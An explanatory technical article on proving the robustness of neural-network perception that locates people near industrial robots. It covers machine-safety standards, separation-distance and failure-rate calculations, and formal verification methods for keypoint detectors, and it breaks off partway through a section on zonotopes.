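# Certifiable robustness of learned perception for robots working near people

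## What does it mean to guarantee that a robot perceives the people around it?

Industrial robots long worked behind fences, but many now share a bench or an aisle with people, and their controllers slow or stop them when somebody comes too close. To do this, a controller needs the person's position, and engineers increasingly want to get it from neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples. The networks take their input from cameras, depth sensors and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Their output is usually right, but researchers in certifiable robustness want a stronger assurance. They call it a certificate, which in this field means a mathematical proof or a statistical bound on a model's output.

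Factories can avoid the problem by keeping the network out of the safety function. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes two production cells in which a laser scanner stops the robot, while a camera with a learned pose network only logs where the operators stand. The software used several shifts of these logs to propose shrinking the protective distance in one cell from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, subject to a safety engineer's review. If the network errs, the proposal gets worse, but the scanner still protects people. Both companies allowed the camera only on the condition that it stayed out of the safety function. Certificates matter once the network's output decides whether the robot stops.

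### From light to robot command

In one example, a robot arm and a worker assemble parts at the same bench, and a stereo camera (two lenses a known distance apart) and a depth sensor or lidar both cover the space. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system. The developers evaluated the system on recorded two-camera footage and also ran it beside a real arm, using a single depth camera.

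The sensors first turn light into numbers. The camera produces two grids of pixel values, and the depth sensor or lidar produces a set of distances. This step involves no learning, but a sensor fault can still make the system misjudge where the worker is. A neural network then has to detect the person in the images, and the same network or another one marks the body joints (13 in the system of Thumm and colleagues). Ordinary geometry combines each joint's positions in the two images into one point in space. Another network takes the last 50 poses (two seconds at 25 frames a second) and forecasts the next ten (0.4 seconds).

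The last step is conventional software. Before each small movement, it computes the path the arm would follow while braking to a halt. It allows the movement only if the arm on that path cannot meet the worker's reachable set, which is all the positions the worker could occupy in that time. This check is correct for the volumes it receives, but if the worker's hand is actually outside them, the check can pass and the arm keeps moving. The dangerous errors are therefore those that leave part of the worker outside the computed volume, since detecting a person who isn't there only stops the robot.

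Three errors of this kind recur along the chain: the detector misses the worker, the pose network misplaces a hand, or the answer comes too late. Zhang, Chong and Youcef-Toumi (2023), in *How Does Perception Affect Safety*, put all three into one formula for a hand and a gripper on a collision course. The probability of collision is

P = (1 − r)^m

where r is the detector's recall, the share of frames in which it finds the hand, and m is the number of frames that the software can process before the two have covered the remaining safe distance. Misplacing the hand shortens that distance. Slow processing reduces m, and this can hurt a great deal. Suppose that 20 cm remain, the gap closes at 1 m/s and recall is 0.9. At 65 milliseconds a frame the software gets three chances and P is 0.001; at 130 milliseconds it gets one, and P is 0.1.

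The formula assumes that frames are independent, but a worker half hidden behind a workpiece stays half hidden for many frames. Misses therefore cluster in consecutive frames, and the true probability can be far higher than the formula gives. Zhang and colleagues also took their detection figures from general tracking videos, not from footage of robots.

*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (2025), a study of a camera-based safety framework from Johannes Kepler University in Linz, compared four kinds of network with a motion-capture system at a real robot cell, using only one test subject. The whole-body detector missed the person entirely in certain poses. The joint estimator often misplaced arms and struggled when something partly hid them. Beyond about five metres from the camera, errors could exceed half a metre. The delay between capturing an image and slowing the robot accounted for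 up to 1.4 m of extra distance, because a person can walk that far in the meantime. Thumm and colleagues, with newer hardware, report a median of 65.86 milliseconds for perception and forecasting alone, during which somebody walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 10 cm. Half the results took longer than the median, and a guarantee has to cover the slowest.

### Why anyone wants a learned detector

A laser scanner avoids most of these errors because it reacts to anything that enters its field, without having to recognise it. Thumm and colleagues point out that safety-zone methods treat every object in the zone as a human and surround it with a cylinder as wide as a person's outstretched arms. This is safe but inefficient. In *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021) complained that a driverless vehicle bringing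 parts to the robot slowed it down just as a person would. They proposed using thermal cameras to tell people from machines, so that the robot could keep a shorter separation distance from machines (the distance below which it must already be slowing or stopping).

Telling a hand from a torso is useful because ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for collaborative robots, sets different force and pressure limits for different parts of the body. The speed at which the arm may still touch someone therefore depends on which part it would touch, and a laser scanner cannot supply that information. In the Linz experiments, the robot tightened three screws on an engine block while a worker did other jobs on it, and the best body-part network cut the cycle time by more than 15 percent compared with a laser scanner. The experiments involved only one subject and one task, so this result is only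 an indication of the possible gain. The study also states that its framework is not a deployable safety system.

### What a proof has to be about

A neural network is a function f that turns an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output f(x), such as the coordinates of a wrist. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual form, in which the numbers pass through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies them by a table of weights, adds an offset and applies a simple nonlinear rule, often just replacing negative values with zero. Each step is elementary arithmetic, but training sets the weights, often millions of them, and no programmer can point to the ones that represent a person. Testing can't provide a guarantee either, because there are far too many possible images to try.

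Adversarial examples show that a good test score can mean little. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) defines them as small variations of an input, crafted to make the network misclassify it. People often cannot see the difference. At the bench, such a variation might make the detector miss a worker who is still plainly visible in the image. This matters even if there is no attacker on the factory floor, because a correct answer on one image does not guarantee a correct answer on almost identical images.

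Defining "almost identical" precisely requires a norm, a measure of the size of a change. The l-infinity norm is the largest change in any single pixel. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance extended to many dimensions. The two norms can rank changes differently. In a grey image of 640 by 480 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, a faint haze that shifts every pixel by 1/255 has an l-infinity size of 0.004 and an l2 size of about 2.2. A single pixel that jumps from black to white has size 1 in both norms, so it is a much larger change than the haze under l-infinity but a smaller one under l2.

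Given a norm, one can write a specification that for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) lies in an acceptable set Y. For the bench, let X contain every stereo image pair in which no pixel differs by more than ε from one recorded pair, and let Y contain every position within five centimetres of the wrist's true position along each axis. X is the perturbation set, the exact set of changed inputs that a certificate covers.

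A verifier is a program that tries to prove such a statement. It reports that the property holds, that it fails, or that the result is unknown. Liu and colleagues define a verifier as sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports it proved. A complete verifier never returns "unknown" and reports a violation only where there is one. Many verifiers give up completeness for speed. They compute an enlarged version of the set of possible outputs. If the enlarged set fits inside Y, the true set does too, but if it doesn't fit, the true set still might. Only soundness matters for the worker's safety, because an incomplete verifier can cause good networks to be rejected, which is expensive but doesn't endanger anyone.

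It is hard to check whether a verifier is sound. If it declares a property proved, a single input inside X with an unacceptable output shows that the verifier is unsound. But the claim is hard to test when no other tool can find such a counterexample, and this problem motivates *SoundnessBench* (2024), a set of test problems for verifiers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, also proved that a verifier can be sound for the ideal network and still fail to bound the output of the deployed one. The two networks can differ because computers round numbers, and the result depends on the hardware and the order of the additions.

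Ideally, X would be the set of all images that contain a person, but nobody can write that set down. Girard-Satabin and colleagues, using the example of pedestrians and cars, point out that there is no exact description of what a pedestrian looks like in every weather and from every camera angle, and that a rule that could identify all such images without error would already be a perfect detector. They therefore include a simulator in the specification. X becomes the set of all images the simulator can render, and a pedestrian is defined as whatever the simulator renders as one. The proof then holds for simulated pedestrians, and how well it transfers to real ones depends on how faithfully the simulator renders them.

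Even a guarantee that covers only small changes to the input can be hard to specify well. *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems* (Liu, 2023) suggests that, for pose estimation, a bound on the error under camera movement or changed lighting would be more practical than one under arbitrary pixel noise. For motion forecasts, it is not clear that the output should stay the same under small changes, because a slightly different arm movement may mean that the worker has stopped assembling and is reaching for something. A sound verifier could therefore prove the wrong property. In one experiment that Liu reports, training on perturbed motions with their original labels reduced a network's accuracy at predicting the worker's intention from 82.5 percent to 58.5 percent. When a human expert checked the labels of the perturbed motions, accuracy rose to 92.0 percent.

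### Every input, nearly certainly every input, or so many failures an hour

People use the word "guarantee" for claims of quite different scope. A local proof covers every input in the perturbation set around one recorded input, without relying on probability. At the bench, it would show that no change of up to ε per pixel, even an adversarial one, could move the estimated wrist out of the five-centimetre box. The proof applies only to that recording, so the claim needs a new proof once the worker moves, even a second later.

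Exact proofs of this sort become computationally demanding as networks grow, so a sampled certificate provides the same guarantee with high probability instead. The best-known technique is randomized smoothing, which runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and derives a guarantee from the distribution of its answers. The guarantee applies to this noise-averaged model, not to the original network. At 99.9 percent confidence, the risk that an unlucky draw of noise has produced a false certificate is 0.1 percent. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses the term "probably sound" for verification methods that are not strictly sound.

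Such a figure differs from a guarantee about the share of inputs, which *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (2023) formalises as a quantitative property requiring the output to be acceptable on at least a proportion p of the input set's volume. If p is 99.9 percent, the property can hold even when the network misses the worker in a thousandth of the neighbourhood. Volume also doesn't measure how often inputs occur, so real disturbances such as glare may repeatedly fall in that thousandth.

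A failure-rate bound applies to a population of situations rather than a single recording. Thumm and colleagues bound the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, which machine-safety standards write as PFHd, at 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ with 99.999 percent confidence. Their population consists of recorded human motions, which they placed at random around a simulated robot so that a person was in its path for 2.3 minutes of each hour. Safety engineers want this kind of number, but it offers no assurance about any particular image. It also no longer applies if people at the real bench move differently from those in the recordings or come near the robot more often. The system assumes that exactly one person is present throughout, so the bound does not cover situations where a second worker walks up to the bench.

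One kind of guarantee does not imply another. Ten thousand local proofs do not establish a failure rate, because nobody knows what fraction of the inputs in a working year will lie within ε of one of the ten thousand recordings. A detector with a low failure rate can still miss the worker every time a particular lamp is on, if that lamp is rarely on in the test population.

Approval is a finding by a manufacturer or an inspection body that a machine or component meets a standard or a law, and it covers much more than a model's output. Thumm and colleagues call their bound "necessary but not sufficient" for performance level d, the grade of reliability that collaborative robots commonly need under the machine-safety standard ISO 13849-1. The standard also requires a suitable control architecture, the ability to detect faults, and protection against common-cause failures, in which one event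 disables several supposedly independent channels. Their system has a single channel and no redundant hardware, so it could not meet the standard's requirements for a fault-tolerant design on its own, however small the failure rate of its networks.

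## How accurate, fast and reliable must the perception be?

Machine-safety standards prescribe how far a robot must stay from a person and how rarely the safety function that maintains that distance may fail. They set no accuracy target for a neural network, so anyone who wants a useful certificate has to derive one from those two requirements.

### The distance at which the robot must react

In speed and separation monitoring, a robot works at full speed while people are far away, slows as they approach and stops before they can touch it. ISO/TS 15066 introduced the usual formula for the distance this takes. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the current text of ISO 10218-2 for integrators (the companies that build robots into production cells), absorbed most of that specification. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*,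 compared the old and new editions and located the formulas in Annex L. That annex is normative, so an integrator who claims to follow the standard has to use it. The separation distance is

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The table gives values for the terms in an imaginary cell where an arm moves at 1.0 m/s towards a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. The system takes 0.1 s to react, and the arm takes another 0.3 s to stop.

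| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's travel while the system reacts and the robot stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| S_r | The robot's travel before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | The robot's travel while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor registers it | 0.10 m |
| Z_d | Uncertainty about the person's position | 0.10 m |
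| Z_r | Uncertainty about the robot's position | 0.01 m |
| S_p | Total | 1.10 m |

The distance the person walks makes up more than half of the total. Perception affects this distance through the reaction time and also determines C and Z_d. The person and robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s, so every 10 milliseconds of computing adds 2.6 cm to the total. An extra 66 milliseconds, about the median that Thumm and colleagues measured for their perception and forecasting, adds 17 cm. A larger network that takes 20 milliseconds longer is therefore worth using only if it cuts the worst position error by more than 5.2 cm.

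The robot contributes almost nothing to the uncertainty. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* reports that its position error is typically 0.1 mm. The person's position is much less certain, even before the network adds its own error, because the scanner has limited resolution, its point clouds are imperfectly aligned, and the software divides space into small cubes. Z_d has to cover all of this plus the network's largest error, because a margin based on the average error would be too small whenever the actual error was larger. A certificate could supply the network's share of Z_d directly. If a proof shows that the wrist lies within 5 cm of its estimated position along each of three axes, that share is 8.7 cm, the distance from the center of the box to a corner.

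The reaction time must also be a worst-case value. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, the Linz researchers measured it with a light bulb. The robot controller switched the bulb on, the vision software looked for the flash in each image, and the researchers timed how long it took from switching on the bulb until the robot had slowed down. The longest delays occurred when the bulb lit up just after the camera had taken a picture, because most of the processing then had to run twice. The researchers tested each network for 300 seconds and took the maximum, although a test of that length cannot rule out a longer delay. They note that the functional-safety standards call for further margins for hardware faults, communication jitter and the longest possible computing cycle.

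Even with perfect perception, the required separation between robot and person would still depend on braking. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through a cell that originally needs 1.90 m of separation. If the reaction time grows by 60 milliseconds, the available braking falls to 1.2 m/s² and the sensing uncertainty rises by 0.10 m, the cell needs about 2.86 m. The weaker braking accounts for 0.70 m of the increase. A controller that still compares its measurements with the old 1.90 m will accept unsafe distances. Stopping time is even harder to determine for walking robots. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), it depends on the balancing software and on where the robot is in its stride, so the study could base its separation distance only on the worst stop it had measured.

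When the available distance is fixed, the same formula gives the highest speed at which the robot may move. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, write it as

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² − 2a(C − d)) − aT − v_h

where d is the current distance, a the robot's braking deceleration, T the reaction time and v_h the person's speed. Here C is the smallest distance they allow between the two. With their settings (2.5 m/s², 0.15 s, 1.6 m/s and 0.25 m), the arm must stand still when the person is within 0.49 m and may move at 0.56 m/s when the person is a metre away. Another 66 milliseconds of delay would reduce that second figure to 0.43 m/s, a loss of almost a quarter.

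These restrictions make the robot much slower. In a 15,000-second simulation that replayed recorded human movements, a controller using this rule ran at an average of 15 percent of its planned speed and completed 41 laps of its task. An alternative tested by Parma and colleagues, which also takes the person's acceleration into account, completed 994 laps, although it strayed further from the planned path. But using acceleration requires more accurate perception, because small errors in position become large errors in acceleration. At 25 frames a second, errors of one centimetre in three successive positions can make the estimated acceleration wrong by up to 25 m/s², more than twice the acceleration of gravity. Smoothing reduces this error but adds delay.

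### When to assume 1.6 m/s and when 2.0 m/s

The walking speed in the example comes from ISO 13855, the standard for positioning protective devices. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* explains the rule in the 2024 edition. Engineers use 2.0 m/s for a reaching arm and 1.6 m/s for a walking person. If a calculation with 2.0 m/s gives more than 500 mm, they may repeat it with 1.6 m/s, but the result must then be at least 500 mm. The lower speed is allowed at longer distances because a person there has to walk first, whereas a hand can quickly cross a short gap. The distance must always be at least 100 mm, even if the calculation gives less.

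The speed assumed for the person can change the required separation distance considerably. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumed that people would move towards a small UR5 arm at no more than 0.8 m/s, given the size of the workspace. The other values were 0.3 m/s for the robot, 0.08 s to react, 0.15 s to stop, 0.08 m of intrusion and 0.02 m for each of the two uncertainties. Assuming steady braking, the distance is about 0.35 m. At 2.0 m/s it would be 0.63 m, which is above the threshold and so allows a recalculation with 1.6 m/s. That gives 0.53 m, about 50% more than at 0.8 m/s. The Linz researchers read ISO/TS 15066 as requiring the fixed speeds whenever no sensor monitors how fast the person is moving. On that reading, a developer who wants to assume a slower person must guarantee the measurement of the person's speed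 as well as their position.

ISO's robot standard cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, and because the reference is dated, only that edition applies. The 2024 edition gives the distance as S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z, where K is the approach speed and T is the overall response time. D_DS replaces the earlier C, according to Controls, Drives & Automation. According to BSI's *Safety of machinery positioning of safeguards* (2024), the new edition also adds a calculation for mobile machines that people may approach from an unknown direction.

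For a light curtain, a row of parallel beams across an opening, C follows from geometry. The humanoid study gives C = 8(d − 14), where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain that detects a 14 mm object needs no allowance for intrusion, and one that detects a 30 mm object needs 128 mm. The spacing of the beams fixes d for any object that blocks light. But whether a neural network finds a hand depends on the glove, the background and how much of the arm is visible, so developers have to establish the smallest body part it will reliably detect in some other way.

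### How rarely the safety function may fail

ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by their probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFHd), from performance level (PL) a, which allows almost 10⁻⁴, to PL e, which requires less than 10⁻⁷. PL d covers the range from 10⁻⁷ up to 10⁻⁶. At the upper end of that range, one robot running day and night would have a dangerous failure about once in 114 years, and a fleet of a thousand would have about nine a year. Most of these failures would injure nobody, because they mean only that the protection was missing at that moment.

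Cristal Standards' *How Effective Implementation Supports Safer Workplaces and more Reliable Robotic Systems* (2026), written by an engineer at the testing company Intertek, lists three inputs that determine the performance level (PL) a function needs: how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to it, and whether they could avoid it. An industrial arm can cause permanent injury, and someone sharing a bench with it is exposed for much of the shift. For this case, the standard's risk graph gives PL d if the person has a realistic chance of stepping out of the way and PL e otherwise.

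The robot standard also sets its own levels. The 2011 edition generally required PL d, though a risk assessment could justify a different level. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition keeps PL d for most robots and requires only PL b where the moving arm weighs no more than 10 kg, exerts no more than 50 N and moves no faster than 250 mm/s. The arm in the worked example moves at four times that speed, so it doesn't qualify for the lower level. For complete cells, a normative annex now sets a minimum level for each safety function, which SICK's *More safety for humans and machines* contrasts with the earlier blanket PL d. This matters for cameras because a function that only warns a worker may need a lower level than one that stops the arm.

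Engineers developed these calculations for components that wear out. The calculations start from each channel's mean time to dangerous failure, where a channel is one complete path from sensor to motor. A channel with a mean time of 100 years fails dangerously about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, slightly too often for PL d. Self-tests can lower the rate enough to qualify. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that these tests detect, weighted by how often each kind occurs. If the tests detect 90 percent of dangerous failures early enough to stop the robot, the remaining rate is roughly 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ an hour.

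The standard also sorts designs into five categories. Categories B and 1 rely on the quality of the components, and category 2 adds periodic self-tests. In category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function, so designers usually install two channels. Category 4 designs must also withstand an accumulation of undetected faults. Two-channel designs also need an assessment of common-cause failures, and Cristal Standards mentions contamination, vibration and badly separated wiring as possible causes. In a stereo camera, low sun through a factory window could affect both lenses at once.

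The older robot standard required category 3 together with PL d. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* reports that category 3 is no longer mandatory if the PFHd is low enough. Markus Winter, interviewed there, wonders whether single-channel safety systems will follow. A system with one camera and one network would benefit from this change if its developers could show that its PFHd was low enough.

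A neural network's perception errors are hard to express as a failure rate. Suppose the software misses a worker who is kneeling beside the bench. No component has broken, and the network will miss the worker again if given the same image. This is a systematic fault, meaning a fault in the specification, design or software that recurs whenever the same conditions do. ISO 13849-1 does not assign such faults a failure rate. It addresses them with rules for development and testing, though how to handle these for machine learning is a separate question. Self-tests don't help much. They can easily detect a dead camera, but they can't distinguish a false report that nobody is present from a true one. A failure rate for a network can therefore only describe how often the conditions that cause it to fail arise, which depends on the workplace as much as on the network.

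### From failures per hour to missed frames

A camera that takes 25 pictures a second takes 90,000 an hour. If every missed person counted as a dangerous failure, a limit of 10⁻⁶ such failures an hour would allow about one miss in 90 billion frames, or 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ per frame. With somebody constantly in view, a detector that finds people in 90 percent of frames would miss them in 9,000 frames an hour. That miss rate is about ten orders of magnitude above the limit, and no plausible improvement in single-frame accuracy would close the gap.

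Most misses are harmless. The formula assumes that the person is heading straight for the arm at walking speed, but real workers mostly stand still, turn away or work at the other end of the bench. In the test population of Thumm and colleagues, people spent 2.3 minutes an hour in the robot's workspace, or about 3,450 frames. Counting only those frames relaxes the limit to 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per frame. But exposure already helped determine the required performance level, so using it again to calculate the failure rate may count the same reduction in risk twice.

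A detector that misses a person in one frame may also find them in the next, and a larger separation distance leaves time for more frames. If the robot must still stop in time after two missed frames in a row, but not after three, the reaction time must include two more frames of 40 milliseconds. This raises the separation distance in the example from 1.10 m to 1.31 m. If misses were independent, as Zhang and colleagues assume in their collision formula, the probability of three in a row would be the cube of the single-frame miss rate. A detector that misses one frame in 1,500 would then meet the limit of 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰.

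The calculation changes greatly when misses cluster. If each miss has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another, a run of three is almost as likely as a single miss. To meet the requirement, the detector must then start such a run in no more than one frame in nearly three billion. Whether it can do so depends largely on how long misses last, which the usual accuracy scores do not measure because they treat each frame separately. A certificate for a single image does not measure this either, unless it can be extended to the whole sequence of images in which the worker approaches.

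### What existing sensor standards test

Makers of light curtains and laser scanners face the same failure-rate requirements, but they also have IEC 61496, a family of standards for testing protective sensors. ISO's robot standard lists the general part, IEC 61496-1:2020, among its references. A laboratory places defined test pieces in the protected field, such as a dark cylinder that stands in for a leg in dark trousers, and the sensor must respond to them throughout the field. The laboratory also exposes the sensor to interfering light from the sun, lamps and flashing beacons. It tests laser scanners with dirt building up on the front window, and the scanner must keep detecting the test piece or switch the machine off. The tests also cover ageing, since a slowly fading light source must not shrink the protected field unnoticed.

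IEC TS 62998, a technical specification, covers sensors that protect people but fall outside these product standards, including combinations of sensors. It requires manufacturers to state the conditions under which their sensor detects people, such as the range of lighting, dust or fog, and to show that it does so dependably up to those limits.

The test pieces work well because any opaque object that is wide enough interrupts a sensor's beam, so a cylinder is a fair substitute for a leg. A network trained on pictures of people may fail to detect the cylinder but still detect the leg. It may also detect a standing worker but miss the same worker bending down, and no small set of test objects covers all the postures, clothes and obstructions that occur in a factory.

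Some camera systems have nevertheless been approved. Parma and colleagues credit IEC TS 61496-4-3, a 2022 specification for stereo cameras, with bringing approved real-time tracking of people to the market. In their experiments, they tracked 18 body points with a Stereolabs ZED 2 camera and used a combined radar and camera sensor to confirm the operator's position.

### If the robot may touch people

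The requirements on perception are much weaker if a collision is harmless. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person as long as the contact stays below thresholds for pain and injury. ISO's standard includes an informative table of force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. Hartmann and colleagues note that integrators now have to verify the contact forces by measurement. If the arm is always slow and soft enough for the most sensitive region it could hit, the cell does not need to detect where the worker is.

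The simple rules require the arm to move slowly, because its kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. An arm moving at 1.0 m/s carries sixteen times as much energy as the same arm at 0.25 m/s. The rules also aren't entirely dependable. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) examined the final draft of the current standard, which treated any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. It cites experiments in which heavy robots exceeded the force limits even at that speed, and others in which sharp edges damaged skin at forces that the limits allow. Stopping the arm once it senses contact is too late to reduce the force of the first impact much.

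Many designs, including the Linz framework, therefore combine the two methods. The arm moves fast while people are far away and slows to a harmless speed when they come near. In the worked example, slowing to 0.25 m/s instead of stopping would shorten the required distance from 1.10 m to about 0.97 m. This lets work proceed more smoothly, but the protection still depends on perception. If the detector misses the worker, the arm does not slow down, and any collision happens at 1.0 m/s.

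The demands on perception rise again when the safety software has to distinguish between kinds of contact. A hand can tolerate up to 20 times as much force when the robot pushes it away in free space as when the robot traps it against a table. SARA shield, the safety software in the 2024 study, therefore computes whether the arm could trap a body part and allows higher speeds where trapping is impossible. It needs the pose of the whole body, with known upper limits on the measurement error and the delay. The researchers obtained those limits from a motion-tracking system, but anyone using an ordinary camera and a neural network would have to prove them.

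## What can formal verification prove about a network that locates people?

Most verifiers prove an upper limit on a network's position error by passing the whole perturbation set through the network at once. In bound propagation, the verifier starts with a range for each pixel and calculates, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain each neuron's value (a neuron is one of the numbers a layer computes). The ranges for the final layer form the enlarged set of outputs that the verifier checks against the specification.

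### From intervals to linear bounds

Take a network with only two inputs, x1 between 0.4 and 0.6 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.3. It computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 − h2

where ReLU is the rule that replaces negative values with zero. Suppose that a person is present and that the detector reports them only if y exceeds 0.1.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks only the smallest and largest possible value of each quantity. Here x1 + x2 lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and x1 − x2 between 0.1 and 0.5. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged as h1 and h2. The lower bound on y is the smallest h1 minus the largest h2, which is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The upper bound is the largest h1 minus the smallest h2, which is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Because this range includes values below 0.1, the verifier can't prove that the detector reports the person.

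In fact the detector always does. h1 is smallest when x1 is 0.4, but h2 is largest when x1 is 0.6, and x1 can't have both values at once. A verifier that keeps the formulas as well as the ranges proves the property by calculating that y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6.

ReLU causes no trouble in this example because its inputs never change sign. If x2 can rise to 0.5, x1 − x2 ranges from −0.1 to 0.5, so h2 equals x1 − x2 for some inputs and zero for others. Linear relaxation encloses this bent curve between straight lines. The upper line joins the two ends of the curve:

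h2 ≤ (5/6)(x1 − x2 + 0.1)

Putting this into the formula for y gives y ≥ x1/6 + 11·x2/6 − 1/12. Over the allowed inputs, the right-hand side is at least 0.167. The true minimum is 0.2, and interval arithmetic would again give a lower bound of 0. The relaxation therefore proves that y exceeds 0.1, but it could not prove that y exceeds 0.18.

CROWN and the verifiers that followed it apply such lines to every undecided neuron in a network. Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, so a verifier can adjust the slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible. α,β-CROWN does this on graphics processors. It came first in an annual contest that tests how well verifiers prove or refute the same properties on hardware of equal cost (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

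### Splitting into cases, and what it costs

Branch and bound can close the gap that relaxation leaves. The verifier treats positive and negative values of x1 − x2 as separate cases. In the positive case, y equals 2·x2, which is at least 0.2. In the negative case, h2 is zero and y equals x1 + x2, which is at least 0.5. Both values exceed 0.18, so the verifier can now complete the proof that failed earlier.

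Every split can double the number of cases, so thirty undecided neurons can produce about a billion cases, and a large network may have many thousands of such neurons. Verifiers try to split the most influential neurons first, and they drop a case as soon as its bounds are tight enough to decide it.

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) hands the same choice to a general-purpose optimiser. It adds a variable a that can only be 0 or 1, depending on whether the neuron is off or on. With z standing for x1 − x2, the constraints for h2 are

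h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ z, h2 ≤ 0.5·a, h2 ≤ z + 0.1·(1 − a)

If a is 0, they force h2 to be zero, and if a is 1, they force it to equal z. This description is exact, so the optimiser will settle any such question given enough time, but this can take very long, and α,β-CROWN uses the method only for smaller networks. Exact verification is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the network's size. *ROSAR* (2024), a study of object detection in sonar images, calls the task infeasible in most cases for detectors as large as YOLOX when computing resources are limited.

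Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. In certified training, they compute bounds on the network's output at every training step and penalise the worst output the bounds allow, as well as the error on the recorded image. This favours weights that keep the bounds narrow, but usually makes the network somewhat less accurate. Adversarial training instead penalises errors on the worst altered images an attack can find. It often makes networks more robust in practice, but does not itself prove that they are robust.

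### From labels to positions

Most work on verification concerns classifiers, which choose one label for an image. Correctness is easy to specify for a classifier because the true label must score higher than every other label. A verifier only has to show that the differences between the true label's score and the other scores stay positive. A position estimate, however, is almost never exactly right, so a specification has to state how much error is acceptable and how to measure it.

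For detectors that draw a box around an object, the usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a person fills a box 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels high, and a verifier has proved that each predicted edge lies within 4 pixels of the true edge. Bounding each area separately gives an IoU of at least 0.47, which is below the common threshold of 0.5. As in the small network, this bound combines extremes that can't occur together, the smallest shared area and the largest predicted box. The real worst case is a predicted box that is 4 pixels too small on every side, which gives an IoU of 0.74. *VerifIoU* (2024), a study of runway detection, compared bounding the areas separately with bounding IoU directly and found the direct method better overall. It leaves certified training for detectors as an open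 question.

However, IoU is a poor measure of safety near a robot. A box around only the upper half of a standing worker has an IoU of 0.5 with the full box, so it can pass the usual threshold even though it leaves out both legs. The safety check at the bench needs the positions of body joints, so verification has to cover keypoints.

A keypoint network typically produces a heatmap, or grid of scores, for each point it has to find, and the software takes the cell with the highest score as the point's position. In *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024), Luo, Wei and colleagues treated each cell as a label, which let them use verifiers built for classifiers. They worked with Boeing engineers and applied the method to an aircraft parked at an airport. The network marks 23 points on the aircraft, and a geometric algorithm uses them to compute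 the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the camera. The researchers derived a separate error limit for each keypoint from the acceptable error in position and orientation.

Separate limits on each keypoint's error are stricter than necessary, because errors in several keypoints can partly cancel out. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) shows this with two keypoints in an image of three by three pixels. The sum of their four coordinate errors must be between −1 and 1. The earlier method turns this into separate limits that allow only the first keypoint to move, and only one pixel sideways. Under the joint limit, the first keypoint may also move one pixel up and one pixel left if the second moves one pixel down.

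### How the keypoint proof works

Luo and Liu begin with a photograph X0 and add up to four altered versions of it. Their perturbation set contains every blend of these images:

X = w0·X0 + w1·X1 + … + wn·Xn

where the weights w are not negative and add up to 1. Mathematicians call such a set a convex hull. Luo and colleagues had introduced it because a pixel-by-pixel norm lets every pixel change independently, whereas a lamp or a shadow changes many pixels together. One darker and one brighter version are enough to cover all the brightness levels in between.

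The set of blended images is less natural when the images differ by an object. Blending a picture of a technician to the left of the aircraft with one of the same technician to the right produces a faint technician on each side, never a solid one in the middle. The proof therefore does not cover somebody walking across the scene. Sets that describe physical movement need different mathematics.

The verifier then pushes the image set through the network and obtains a set of heatmaps in the form

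Z = C + α1·G1 + … + αm·Gm, with each α between −1 and 1

This shape is a zonotope. C is a central set of heatmaps, and each G is a pattern of changes across many cells. The cells share the same α values, so the zonotope preserves relations between them, much as the linear formulas did in the small network. The zonotope contains every heatmap that the network can produce from the image set, and usually some that it can't.

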